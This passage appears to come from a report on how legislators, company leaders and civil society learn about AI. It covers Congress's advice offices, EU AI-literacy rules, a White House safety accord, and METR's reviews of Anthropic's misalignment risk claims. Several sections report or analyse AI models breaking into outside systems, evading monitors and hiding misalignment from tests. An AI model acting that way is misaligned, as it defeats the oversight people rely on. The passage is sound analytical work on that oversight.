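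The Horizon Fellowship also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. It funds one or two years of full-time work, at salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to Rutgers's advertisement for the 2027 round. Earlier fellows have gone to the White House, the Department of War, the Department of Commerce, Senate committees and House offices. Applicants need no policy experience, and fellows prepare with ten weeks of part-time online training. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) puts the number of fellows and alumni at more than 100.

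Both programmes are small. Even if each of the 15 TechCongress fellows had joined a different member's office, they would have covered fewer than 3% of those offices, and some joined committees instead. Fellowships are also temporary, so a fellow who helps draft a major bill in her first summer may leave before the final vote, taking with her the knowledge of why the drafters chose one definition over another.

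Some fellows stay in Congress, which is probably the best outcome for Congress. Charlie Mlcek was an AI policy fellow with the House Energy and Commerce Committee before he joined the staff of Representative Bob Latta, where he now leads on AI. He also attended the Stanford boot camp in August 2026. An expert who stays in government will gradually lose touch with the technology, and spending a few days a year among researchers is a sensible remedy. Without such training, a fellowship programme renews its expertise only when a new fellow arrives, typically after a year or two.

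### The office that Congress closed

Congress once had a permanent expert staff devoted to studying technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created the office in 1972, when members had to rely heavily on the executive branch for technical advice. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed OTA. In more than two decades, its staff and contractors produced about 750 reports and papers, which set out options and their likely effects without recommending one. By 1995 OTA had 190 employees, a budget of about $22 million and around 50 publications a year, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995).

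Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The new Republican majority was trying to shrink the government and started with Congress itself. But critics had been building a case against the office for a long time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) most often complained that it was slow. Its staff defined the question, gathered evidence, consulted experts and sent drafts to reviewers, which could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that too many reports came out well after Congress had made its decision. Supporters replied that OTA also gave briefings and testimony while a study was under way. Representative Rush Holt said in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful. That may be true of reports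 on energy or missile defence, but the delay would be much more damaging for AI. An 18-month study that began in June 2025 would come out in December 2026, and its chapter on what AI agents can do would have needed several rewrites by then.

Critics also accused OTA of bias. Its work in the 1980s on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield angered conservatives. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's independence and quality control in 1984 but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan. Holt believed that OTA's experts thought the shield wouldn't work as claimed, and said so. A useful advisory office will sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions, so some anger of this kind was unavoidable. But OTA was badly placed to survive it, because most members of Congress could not commission studies and had little reason to defend the office. Only committee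 chairs, the governing board and OTA's own director could start a study, and Democrats controlled the House for almost all of OTA's existence.

In 1995, OTA's opponents won by arguing that it duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, agreed that OTA had done a good job but said other agencies could do the same work. An attempt to save most of its staff by moving them to the Congressional Research Service failed. Senator Daniel Inouye warned that the agencies expected to take over its work had different jobs and would probably face cuts themselves.

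The 1972 law is still in force, so Congress could reopen OTA by funding it. The House voted $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

### The offices that took over

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, began producing technology assessments in 2002. It published 16 by 2019, fewer than one a year. GAO then set up a larger science and technology team, which started with 49 staff and expected to have 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). By February 2025 that team had published 32 assessments.

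GAO has tried to avoid OTA's reputation for slowness by offering quick advice as well as longer studies. Its experts can review a draft bill or prepare a member for a hearing in as little as 24 hours, and they did more than 90 such consultations in 2024. A two-page Science & Tech Spotlight takes three months. Full assessments take longer, though the team has shortened some, including one on how companies develop generative AI. By its own assessment, GAO has largely closed the gaps in scientific advice that an outside review found in 2019.

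The team has to divide its time between AI and other technologies. Of 44 assessments that GAO lists as finished or under way since 2019, eight have AI in the title, and the rest range from wind energy to cloud seeding. Subjects of the AI assessments include medical diagnosis, drug development, cybersecurity and the environmental and human effects of generative AI. These reports are useful to a committee starting work on a subject, but they can't cover the capabilities of a model released last month.

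GAO's staff is also shrinking. Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress* warned that 2,200 of the agency's jobs were at risk and that it might lose technology assessment altogether. Congress instead kept GAO's appropriation flat at $811.9 million, but costs rose. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, told a Senate subcommittee that even with the increase she requested, the agency would have about 10% fewer staff in 2027 than at the end of the 2024 financial year. FedScoop reports that more than 120 employees took early retirement or a payment to leave in a first round of offers, and that the losses have been a particular problem for GAO's own IT department.

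Congressional staff with an ordinary question are most likely to call the Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress. According to Citizen Portal, CRS has about 596 employees and sends congressional offices about 75,000 custom responses a year. That is roughly 126 per employee, including non-researchers, so most answers have to be brief. Any congressional office can ask, and the analysts give both parties the same confidential, nonpartisan service. They are better at explaining what a bill would change, or what earlier laws have done, than at judging a new AI model.

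CRS hopes to use AI to work faster, but in early tests only about 3% of the bill summaries written by language models met its accuracy standard, its director told a House committee in June (hearing summarised in Govly, 2026). She asked for $1.6 million to hire five specialists in AI and data. The Library of Congress separately wants $5.4 million for its own AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Representative Morgan Griffith said at the same hearing that he worried about partisan answers from chatbots, FedScoop reports. Biased summaries could harm CRS more than late ones, because both parties trust it.

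Britain has kept its equivalent of OTA, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which has advised both houses since 1989. Its staff interview researchers, officials, companies and campaigners, write a briefing of about four pages called a POSTnote, and send it to outside experts for review. Doctoral students on placements of about three months do much of the research and drafting, which gives the permanent office a steady supply of recent specialists. Members can read a POSTnote quickly, but it is too short to settle a technical dispute. Like OTA's reports, POSTnotes set out the evidence without recommending a policy.

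### State task forces

Few US states have anything like GAO or POST, so many legislators have proposed temporary task forces on AI. These bring together a mix of legislators, officials, academics and business people to study the subject and report back. Kansas Health Institute (2026) compared the bills as they stood on 13 February 2026.

The proposals differ most in who would conduct the study. Alaska's task force would consist of seven legislators. Kentucky's would have included four academics from AI and engineering centres at the state's two largest universities, but the resolution failed. Hawaii's council would have up to seven outside members, alongside legislators and the heads of more than a dozen public bodies. All three proposals limited members to an advisory role.

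Guam has created a task force by law, with 11 voting members. It must send the legislature a progress report within four months of its first meeting and a preliminary framework for regulation within a year. The final report is due after 18 to 20 months, and the task force dissolves after two years unless the legislature extends it. The progress reports are useful because legislators can act on them before the final report. Hawaii's bill sets a deadline of 31 December 2027 for the final report.

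Alaska's proposed task force was to report by 31 January 2026 and expire two days later, but in mid-February the legislature still had not passed the resolution to create it.

Task forces can teach their members a great deal, and a legislator who has spent a year questioning experts may become the person colleagues ask about AI. But the group then disbands, and its advice ages. Illinois has tried to address this by asking for a report by the end of 2024 and an addendum on the same subjects two years later, though that is a long wait for an update on AI agents.

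### Which of them can answer a question this week?

| | Time to answer a new question | Depth | How long the people stay | When the material changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short course | Next session, often a year away | Introductory, across many topics | Until they change jobs or lose an election | Yearly at Stanford; rarely for a one-off course |
| Placed fellow | Often the same day | Deep in one field | One or two years | When a new fellow arrives |
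| Quick advice from GAO | From 24 hours | Enough for one decision | Permanent staff, but fewer of them | With each request |
| Full technology assessment | Months, and at OTA often 18 or more | Greatest | Permanent staff plus contractors | With a new study |
| State task force | One to two years | Depends on its members | Until the final report | Once or twice |

The bill in the earlier example requires safeguards for any model that can solve half of 40 written laboratory problems. On Tuesday a member proposes raising the threshold from 20 problems to 30, and the vote is on Thursday. The sponsor says this will spare small companies needless paperwork.

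An aide who has been to Stanford should recognise that the threshold matters and know a professor to phone. CRS could explain how the amendment fits with the rest of the bill and what witnesses told the committee about it. GAO could comment on the draft by Wednesday if the right expert is free. The full assessments would be useful background only for people who had already read them.

A fellow who has worked on evaluations could do more, because she would be in the office when the amendment arrived and could work out its effect that afternoon. If each problem is an independent try, a model that solves 70% of such problems on average would almost always reach the old threshold of 20, but would reach 30 only about 31% of the time. The amendment would probably exempt that model, even though its developer might not be a small company. The fellow could explain this to the senator in a half-page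 memo the same day.

An office without a fellow could get much of the same help from GAO if it knew to ask. This suggests that Congress would gain more from keeping a few AI testing specialists permanently at GAO or CRS, available to every office, than from adding the same number of fellows to individual offices. Fellows would still be better for the committees that write most AI legislation, where somebody has to follow a bill for months. The courses would then only need to teach aides in the other offices to recognise a problem in time to ask the specialists for help.

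All of these people would need to know how current models score on the 40 problems. GAO and CRS advise on technology but do not routinely test frontier models, and a fellow in a Senate office has neither the computers nor the access to test them. The law that created OTA forbade it to run laboratories or test facilities. Whoever writes the memo on Wednesday has to get the score from a developer or someone else who has tested the model.

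## What are company leaders expected to understand?

Leaders of a company that builds frontier models can ask a colleague for a model's test score, how hard the testers tried, and how well the next, unreleased model is doing. Most company leaders who make decisions about AI have much less access to this information. They run hospitals, banks or haulage firms that buy AI from somebody else, and most of what they know about a product comes from the vendor.

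The leaders of a hospital that uses AI need to know what to ask the vendor and where their own staff are likely to make mistakes. An AI developer's directors have in-house experts and test results, but they have to notice when executives leave something out, and sometimes have to delay a profitable release. The European Union has made AI literacy a legal duty for both kinds of organization. In the United States, the largest developers have promised the White House that their boards will oversee safety.

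### The European duty to teach staff

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use AI systems in their work. It applies to companies of any size and sector, so a five-person design studio that uses a chatbot must comply. Companies outside the EU must also comply if people use their systems in the EU.

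The original Article 4 required companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff, and contractors and others who operated AI for them, had a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of answers about the original text, staff needed at least a general understanding of AI and of the risks of the particular systems they used, at a level suited to what they already knew. People who wrote advertisements with ChatGPT, for instance, should know that it can generate false information. Telling staff to read the instructions would often not be enough, but companies did not have to test anyone, issue certificates or appoint an AI officer.

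The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the article on 27 July 2026. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The duty still covers the same people, and companies must still consider how they use the system and whom it affects. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and both it and the member states must help companies, particularly small ones.

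The original duty was already weaker than the word "ensure" suggests, since a company only had to do its best and nobody had to measure the result. Losing the word "sufficient" matters more than losing "ensure", because an inspector can no longer ask whether the staff know enough, only whether the company took suitable steps to teach them.

National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each member state, enforce Article 4. National law sets the penalties, so the same failure may be punished more heavily in one country than in another. Member states were due to adopt those laws by August 2025, but Germany's, which covers both authorities and sanctions, got the upper house's consent only on 10 July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law*. The European Commission expected penalties to be more likely if poor training led to an incident.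 It scheduled enforcement to begin in early August 2026, about a week after the weaker text took effect, so the stricter duty was law for almost 18 months without any authority supervising it.

Both versions largely leave out company leaders. In its answers, the Commission describes the duty as covering people who deal directly with an AI system. A chief executive who has a chatbot summarise her board papers presumably counts, but only for that use. Article 4 doesn't require her to understand a system she buys for other people to operate.

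Company law does not fill this gap very well. Courts are reluctant to second-guess directors' decisions, according to *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which looks to codes of good practice instead. Guidance on the UK's Corporate Governance Code says it is important for boards to make sure that management keeps up with technological change and with the company's own use of AI. South Africa's King Code prompts boards to plan how they will use new technology ethically. A board can follow both codes by asking management good questions, but directors must at least know enough to think of them.

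### A haulage company buys a hiring tool

Suppose a haulage company with 300 employees buys a program that reads job applications and scores each one out of 100. Four recruiters use the scores, with help from an outside agency. The managing director approved the purchase after the vendor gave her a demonstration. Article 4 covers the recruiters and the agency's staff under either text. It does not cover the warehouse workers, who never use the program, and it probably does not cover the managing director.

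If the company only shows the recruiters an hour-long video about writing prompts for chatbots, it does not comply with the old text, because the recruiters learn nothing about the program they use. It probably does not comply with the new text either, because support for AI literacy still has to take account of the setting and the applicants, and the video covers neither.

If the company instead runs a good half-day session on the scoring program, one recruiter may still leave believing that a score of 82 means an 82% chance that the applicant will do the job well. Under the old text, an inspector could argue that the recruiter did not know enough, and the company would have to show that it had done its best. Under the new text, the company can reply that it took suitable measures and did not have to guarantee what any one person learned.

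Her mistake could be serious. Suppose 600 people apply and the program longlists 60. Of the applicants, 200 have career gaps of more than a year, often because they were looking after children, and only six of them make the list. That is 3%, compared with 13.5% of everyone else. A recruiter who trusts the number would see only 60 promising candidates, but one who knew that such programs can reproduce the preferences of past employers might compare these rates and ask the vendor to explain the difference.

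A rejected applicant who wanted damages would have to rely on national law, because the AI Act creates no right to compensation. The company's training could still matter in court. *AI literacy*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's guidance on the amended article, warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if somebody suffers harm. It therefore recommends recording what the training covered, how long it lasted and who attended.

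Recruitment programs also fall into the Act's high-risk category. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 will require the haulage company to ensure that staff who handle the program have enough training to oversee it. The change to Article 4 therefore matters less for a hiring tool than for an ordinary chatbot. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a brief from the European technology think tank Interface, would go further, putting people who oversee hiring tools in the highest of three training tiers and assessing their competence at least once a year, or whenever the system changes.

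The managing director's decision affected more applicants than any recruiter's. She could have asked whether the vendor had tested the program on applicants for similar jobs, how the scores differed between groups and whether the vendor would tell her when it changed the underlying model. Her company could also run its own test by rescoring the same 50 old applications after every update. It would find out in an afternoon whether the program had started to score the same people differently.

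### Was it right to weaken the duty?

In the regulation's preamble, the European Union gave three reasons for the change: strict obligations did not suit every kind of company, they added paperwork, especially for small firms, and AI literacy should be a priority whatever the law requires. The point about small firms is fair, since a design studio shouldn't need legal advice on whether its two chatbot users know enough. But the preamble refers to data on the burden without giving any figures, and the original article already let companies fit their training to their circumstances. The last reason is weak because it applies equally to fire safety, which is still a legal requirement.

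Interface's brief contains evidence that makes a better case for the change, though the brief does not use it that way. It cites a 2024 review by Lintner, which found that the validated AI literacy tests were made for students and the general public. Few had passed more than basic checks, and none had been tried across cultures. An inspector deciding whether a recruiter's knowledge was "sufficient" would have had no reliable way to measure it, and two inspectors could easily have reached opposite conclusions about the same company. For similar reasons, Interface advises against certificates in AI literacy until a good test exists.

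However, a company could meet a duty to take measures by documenting that all its staff attended a course, even if they learned nothing useful from it. This is a realistic worry, since Interface notes that corporate training often emphasizes productivity over AI's limits and possible harms. Keeping the word "sufficient" would have given companies and regulators a reason to develop the missing tests. The duty also applies to more companies every year as AI use grows. Eurostat figures in the brief show that 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large enterprises, the share was 55%.

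The new wording seems about right for staff who occasionally use a chatbot. For systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, the EU should have kept a duty about what people actually know, though Article 26 will achieve much of the same result if the authorities enforce it. We can't conclude that the original Article 4 failed in practice, because authorities never began enforcing it.

### What six developers promised the White House

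On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page accord. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work. An independent board committee should receive their reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find. The companies should also prevent their models from breaking into other people's systems. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and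 OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

The White House published dates for these promises on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
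| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A board committee that meets on time will review the company's compliance at most a few weeks after many of the auditors start, and possibly on the day the standards take effect, so it is unlikely to have an audit report to read. The wording for the board is also the softest of the five. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

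The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race dynamics that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. According to the accord, governments may eventually turn its measures into law, but until then a company that misses a deadline risks little more than embarrassment.

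Lawsuits and investors may put more pressure on directors than the accord does. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and acknowledges that errors or misalignment in autonomous systems could do real harm. Under US securities law, directors can be personally liable for material misstatements in a prospectus, so they have good reason to check whether its account of the risks is accurate.

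The board committee could still be useful, because a company's staff may know about a danger that its directors never hear of. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about the security of its models months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people who understood the problem. A committee that heard directly from the safety team might have learned of those concerns in time to act on them.

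### How should a director read the audit?

An auditor under the accord assesses whether a company's controls are working, which is narrower than assessing whether its models are safe. Controls can work as designed and still miss a kind of behaviour that nobody had thought of, so a director who confuses the two assessments will find a clean report too reassuring.

A company that sets itself an easy standard could get an excellent report. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that the company did not write. The accord's signatories are to meet regularly to agree on AI safety standards, but the minimum standards due in January are internal. Directors should therefore read the standard before the result, and compare it with those of the other five companies if they can get them.

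Suppose a company has a monitor that is meant to raise an alarm when one of its AI agents tries to enter an outside system. An auditor stages 200 such attempts, and the monitor catches 190, or 95%. According to a later page of the audit report, the monitor covers only 60% of what the agents do. If real attempts are spread evenly across all the agents' work, the monitor will catch 57% of them (0.95 × 0.6). A director reading the report should also ask who designed the staged attempts, because a capable model trying to avoid the monitor might choose a less obvious route than the staged ones.

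Suppose the report also states that the auditor ran 300 ordinary tasks and saw no attempt to enter an outside system. This sounds conclusive, but a model that misbehaves on 1% of tasks would get through 300 of them without an incident about one time in twenty:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The auditor can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 1%. A company whose agents do 10,000 similar tasks a day could still have close to 100 incidents daily. A director should ask how high the true rate could be, given the number of tests.

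She also needs to know which model the auditor tested. An audit started in January may describe a model the company has replaced by April, possibly with one better at recognising tests. The committee should agree in advance on what triggers a new audit, such as a model that comes close to a capability threshold in the company's own safety framework. It should also find out who chose the auditor, what the auditor asked to see and what the company refused to show. If independent reviewers have examined the company's claims about risk, the directors can compare the reviewers' conclusions with the auditor's.

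A director needs to know enough to notice that the 95% and 60% figures belong in the same calculation, and to be independent enough to raise this in front of the executives who wrote the presentation.

### Does expertise on the board change what a company does?

*Achieving Responsible AI through ESG* (2024), a study based on discussions with companies, calls AI expertise on boards vital. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the criteria many investors use to judge how responsibly a company behaves. The study praises the retailer MercadoLibre and the bank ANZ for improving their boards' abilities. Its claim that expertise is vital is informed opinion supported by examples, which cannot show what the same companies would have done with less knowledgeable boards.

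Surveying many companies would not settle the matter either. Suppose 60 of 100 large companies have an AI expert on the board, compared with 10 of 100 small ones. Half of the large companies and a tenth of the small ones audit their AI systems, and having an expert makes no difference to either rate. The survey would still find audits at 44% of the companies with an expert and 22% of those without, because large companies are more likely to have both. Adjusting for size would remove this error, but it is harder to adjust for a chief executive who cares about safety and so pays for audits and recruits experts.

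Scandals can also lead to expert appointments, which would make experts look harmful. Incident counts are an unreliable measure too, because a board that asks better questions will probably uncover more incidents. In the first year, a company with an improved board could look worse than a competitor that isn't checking.

A convincing study would need some companies to gain expertise for reasons unrelated to their own attitude to safety. The accord will not help much, because all six signatories made the same promises at once and the developers that stayed out differ in many other ways. Europe may offer a better opportunity if some countries seriously enforce the training duties before others do. Researchers could then compare similar companies on either side of a border, before and after enforcement begins. That comparison would cover staff training, so they would still have to find out whether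 directors behave in the same way.

Adding an expert to the board is more likely to help a company that buys AI than one that builds it. The haulage company had nobody who knew what to ask the vendor, and one well-informed director could have changed that. OpenAI already employs many of the people who know its models best. Another expert on its board would add less than a director who hears directly from those people and whose income doesn't depend on the next release.

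## How do civil society groups learn about AI and check claims about it?

Campaign groups, unions, newspapers and think tanks have no colleagues inside an AI company to ask. If a union wants to know whether a new model could do its members' jobs, it has to rely on what the developer publishes and what other outsiders have found. Its officials need some training to understand either. A few nonprofit and university groups have enough expertise to test models themselves, and they produce much of the public evidence on what AI can do.

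### Courses for campaigners, unions and journalists

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit based in London, runs free online courses on AI safety and governance. Participants discuss assigned readings in small groups led by a facilitator. More than 5,000 people took part between 2022 and 2025, far more than have attended Stanford's boot camp. But many of them hoped to work on AI safety full time, so the total doesn't show how many union officials or local campaigners took part.

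Even a free course takes up a lot of a small group's time. If one of a charity's two employees takes a 25-hour course in one week, the charity loses a third of its working hours that week. Spreading the course over five weeks cuts the loss to about 7% a week, so part-time courses suit small groups better than boot camps.

Other training targets particular professions. The Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that supports journalism, offers reporters and editors free training in covering AI. In December 2023, Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, agreed that Microsoft's experts would teach union leaders and workers about AI. These experts know Microsoft's products well, but they are unlikely to spend much time on when a union should oppose using them.

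Some civil society groups teach governments about AI. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) praise AI Safety Asia for giving civil servants the basic knowledge to write policies that suit their own countries. They also praise the Global Center on AI Governance, which opened in South Africa in 2024 and does research for policymakers across Africa. The centre's Global Index on Responsible AI compares how governments handle AI, and its first edition covered 138 countries. Okolo and Raji call the centre influential but give no figures for how many people either organisation has reached or what the work costs.

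### What limits participation outside rich countries

Okolo and Raji use "Global Majority" to mean the countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. Many of the obstacles they describe arise long before anyone could apply for a course. In low- and middle-income countries, an estimated 70% of children cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Only 27% of people in low-income countries and 37% of people in Africa are online, compared with 67% worldwide.

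People who reach university face other problems. Many of the leading AI degrees are in the United States and Britain, and many courses are in English. Universities elsewhere have started to teach AI, but often without enough computing power, up-to-date courses or specialist staff. Many graduates who become experts leave for better-paid jobs abroad. A free online course in English leaves most of these problems unsolved and mainly helps people who already have a degree, good English and a reliable internet connection.

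Expertise doesn't guarantee influence. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, opened for signature in September 2024. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, so they evidently had people with the necessary expertise. Yet as of July 2025, none of the 16 signatories came from the Global Majority. Okolo and Raji object to Global Majority countries having only a marginal role in meetings or signing agreements that others have drafted. They want the leadership of international groups to rotate, with funding for travel and local research.

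Rwanda took the initiative by hosting an AI summit in April 2025. It drew more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries, and 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the resulting declaration. Endorsing a declaration is easy, but hosting a summit at least lets a government choose what people discuss.

The choice of what to measure also matters. The African Union's AI strategy lists electronic waste, threats to water supplies from data centres and the erosion of indigenous knowledge among the risks. American evaluators mostly test whether frontier models can write software, attack networks or escape human control. Their results would help a Kenyan official worried about cyberattacks, but not a campaigner who wants to know how much water a data centre will take from her town.

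### Who tests AI from outside?

METR is a Californian nonprofit that studies how well AI agents can work on their own and whether they could do serious harm. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR can test a released model much as a customer would use it, but it needs a company's cooperation to learn about internal systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the agents developers use in their own work.

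Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, estimates how much money developers spend and how much computing power they use, and runs benchmarks on their models. Developers rarely publish their training costs, so Epoch estimates them from public information. It mostly tests models through the same paid services that customers use, although it has sometimes had closer ties to a developer, as when OpenAI commissioned problems for Epoch's mathematics benchmark. Epoch and METR built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing the original code. METR (2026) reports that current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

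ARC Prize, another nonprofit, sets puzzles that most people can solve but that have been hard for AI models. It keeps some puzzles secret so that developers can't train on them. In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a model called o3 before release. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 was different and scored lower when ARC Prize tested it. The earlier result was correct, but it applied to a model that the public never received. An outside group with early access depends on the developer to say whether the model changed afterwards.

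Stanford HAI's AI Index is an annual report that mostly collects other people's data, including Epoch's, on research, patents, investment, laws and benchmark scores. Jack Clark co-wrote both the 2024 edition and the 2021 proposal for government monitoring. The index requires no special access to models, but it can only report what developers and testers have made public, and some results are many months old when it appears.

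Researchers and campaigners rely heavily on these sources but can easily misquote them. Okolo and Raji take their forecast that training a leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027 from Epoch, and their patent figures from the AI Index. They also cite the 2025 index for the claim that industry produced 55% of notable AI models, but that edition's headline figure was nearly 90% for 2024. A campaigner who quoted the lower figure would understate her case about corporate power.

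Testing a model as a customer also has technical limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that repeating a test exactly may require the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. She added that an agent's performance depends partly on the software around the model, so a weaker model with better software could beat a stronger one. Two groups can therefore report different results for the same model even if neither makes a mistake.

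### How METR reviewed Anthropic's safety claim

In August 2026 Anthropic published a long assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. It rated the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic supports the last claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models,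 and its alignment tests. Anthropic judges that each kind of evidence alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that all four together make it "very unlikely".

That step is sound only if the four kinds of evidence, like Goldman's experts, are at least partly independent. In an invented example, the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 1, and each kind of evidence divides them by four. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 256, a chance of about 0.4%. If a single error could undermine all four, they count as one, and the chance is still 20%. A reviewer of any such argument should ask which case is closer to the truth.

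On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

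METR's reason for agreeing makes a large difference to what happens next. In simplified form:

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe if misaligned)

A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities needs to be checked again for every more capable model. Suppose the evidence cannot rule out a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, but the model is so limited that misalignment would lead to catastrophe only one time in 1,000. The risk is then 0.02%. If the evidence about alignment stays the same but a more capable successor could cause a catastrophe one time in ten, the risk rises to 2%, a hundred times higher.

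News coverage could easily leave this point out. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. A journalist who reported only the second half would have given readers the impression that an independent group had approved Anthropic's safety case.

### What could METR verify?

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence Anthropic presented, but not whether Anthropic had described its own tests accurately or left out unfavourable results.

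Outsiders can judge a model's capability better than its alignment. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) notes that it had measured time horizons for several Claude models itself. Nobody can measure in the same way whether a model has hidden harmful aims. METR's agreement therefore rested mainly on the part of the argument that outsiders can best check. But ordinary customers cannot test every model in the August report, because it also covers unreleased ones.

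Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions and allowed publication, although the review was plainly critical. METR changed only minor wording, some clarifications and details of method, without altering any conclusion. The veto would still matter to anyone judging a company by its published reviews, because any review the company had blocked would be missing.

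METR has critically reviewed Anthropic more than once. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts and on conversations with staff. Anthropic again supplied unpublished material for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued in February that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe, and METR replied that the report did not adequately support this claim.

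Outside evaluators have since gained much better access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, though those examiners have legal authority and METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it.

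METR published its first results under the new arrangement on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. An outsider who read only Anthropic's public report would have had much weaker grounds for saying so.

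Better access for METR meant that readers saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot examine it to judge METR's interpretation for themselves.

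Readers could see the complete October review, but the reviewers had only a report to work from. The reviewers in November knew far more, although readers had to trust them. The November arrangement is better overall because a well-informed reviewer can notice what a company leaves out of its report. It would be better still if a second group, independent of both METR and Anthropic, could read the unredacted evidence and say whether it agreed. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators who work inside companies.

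### Does technical training widen participation?

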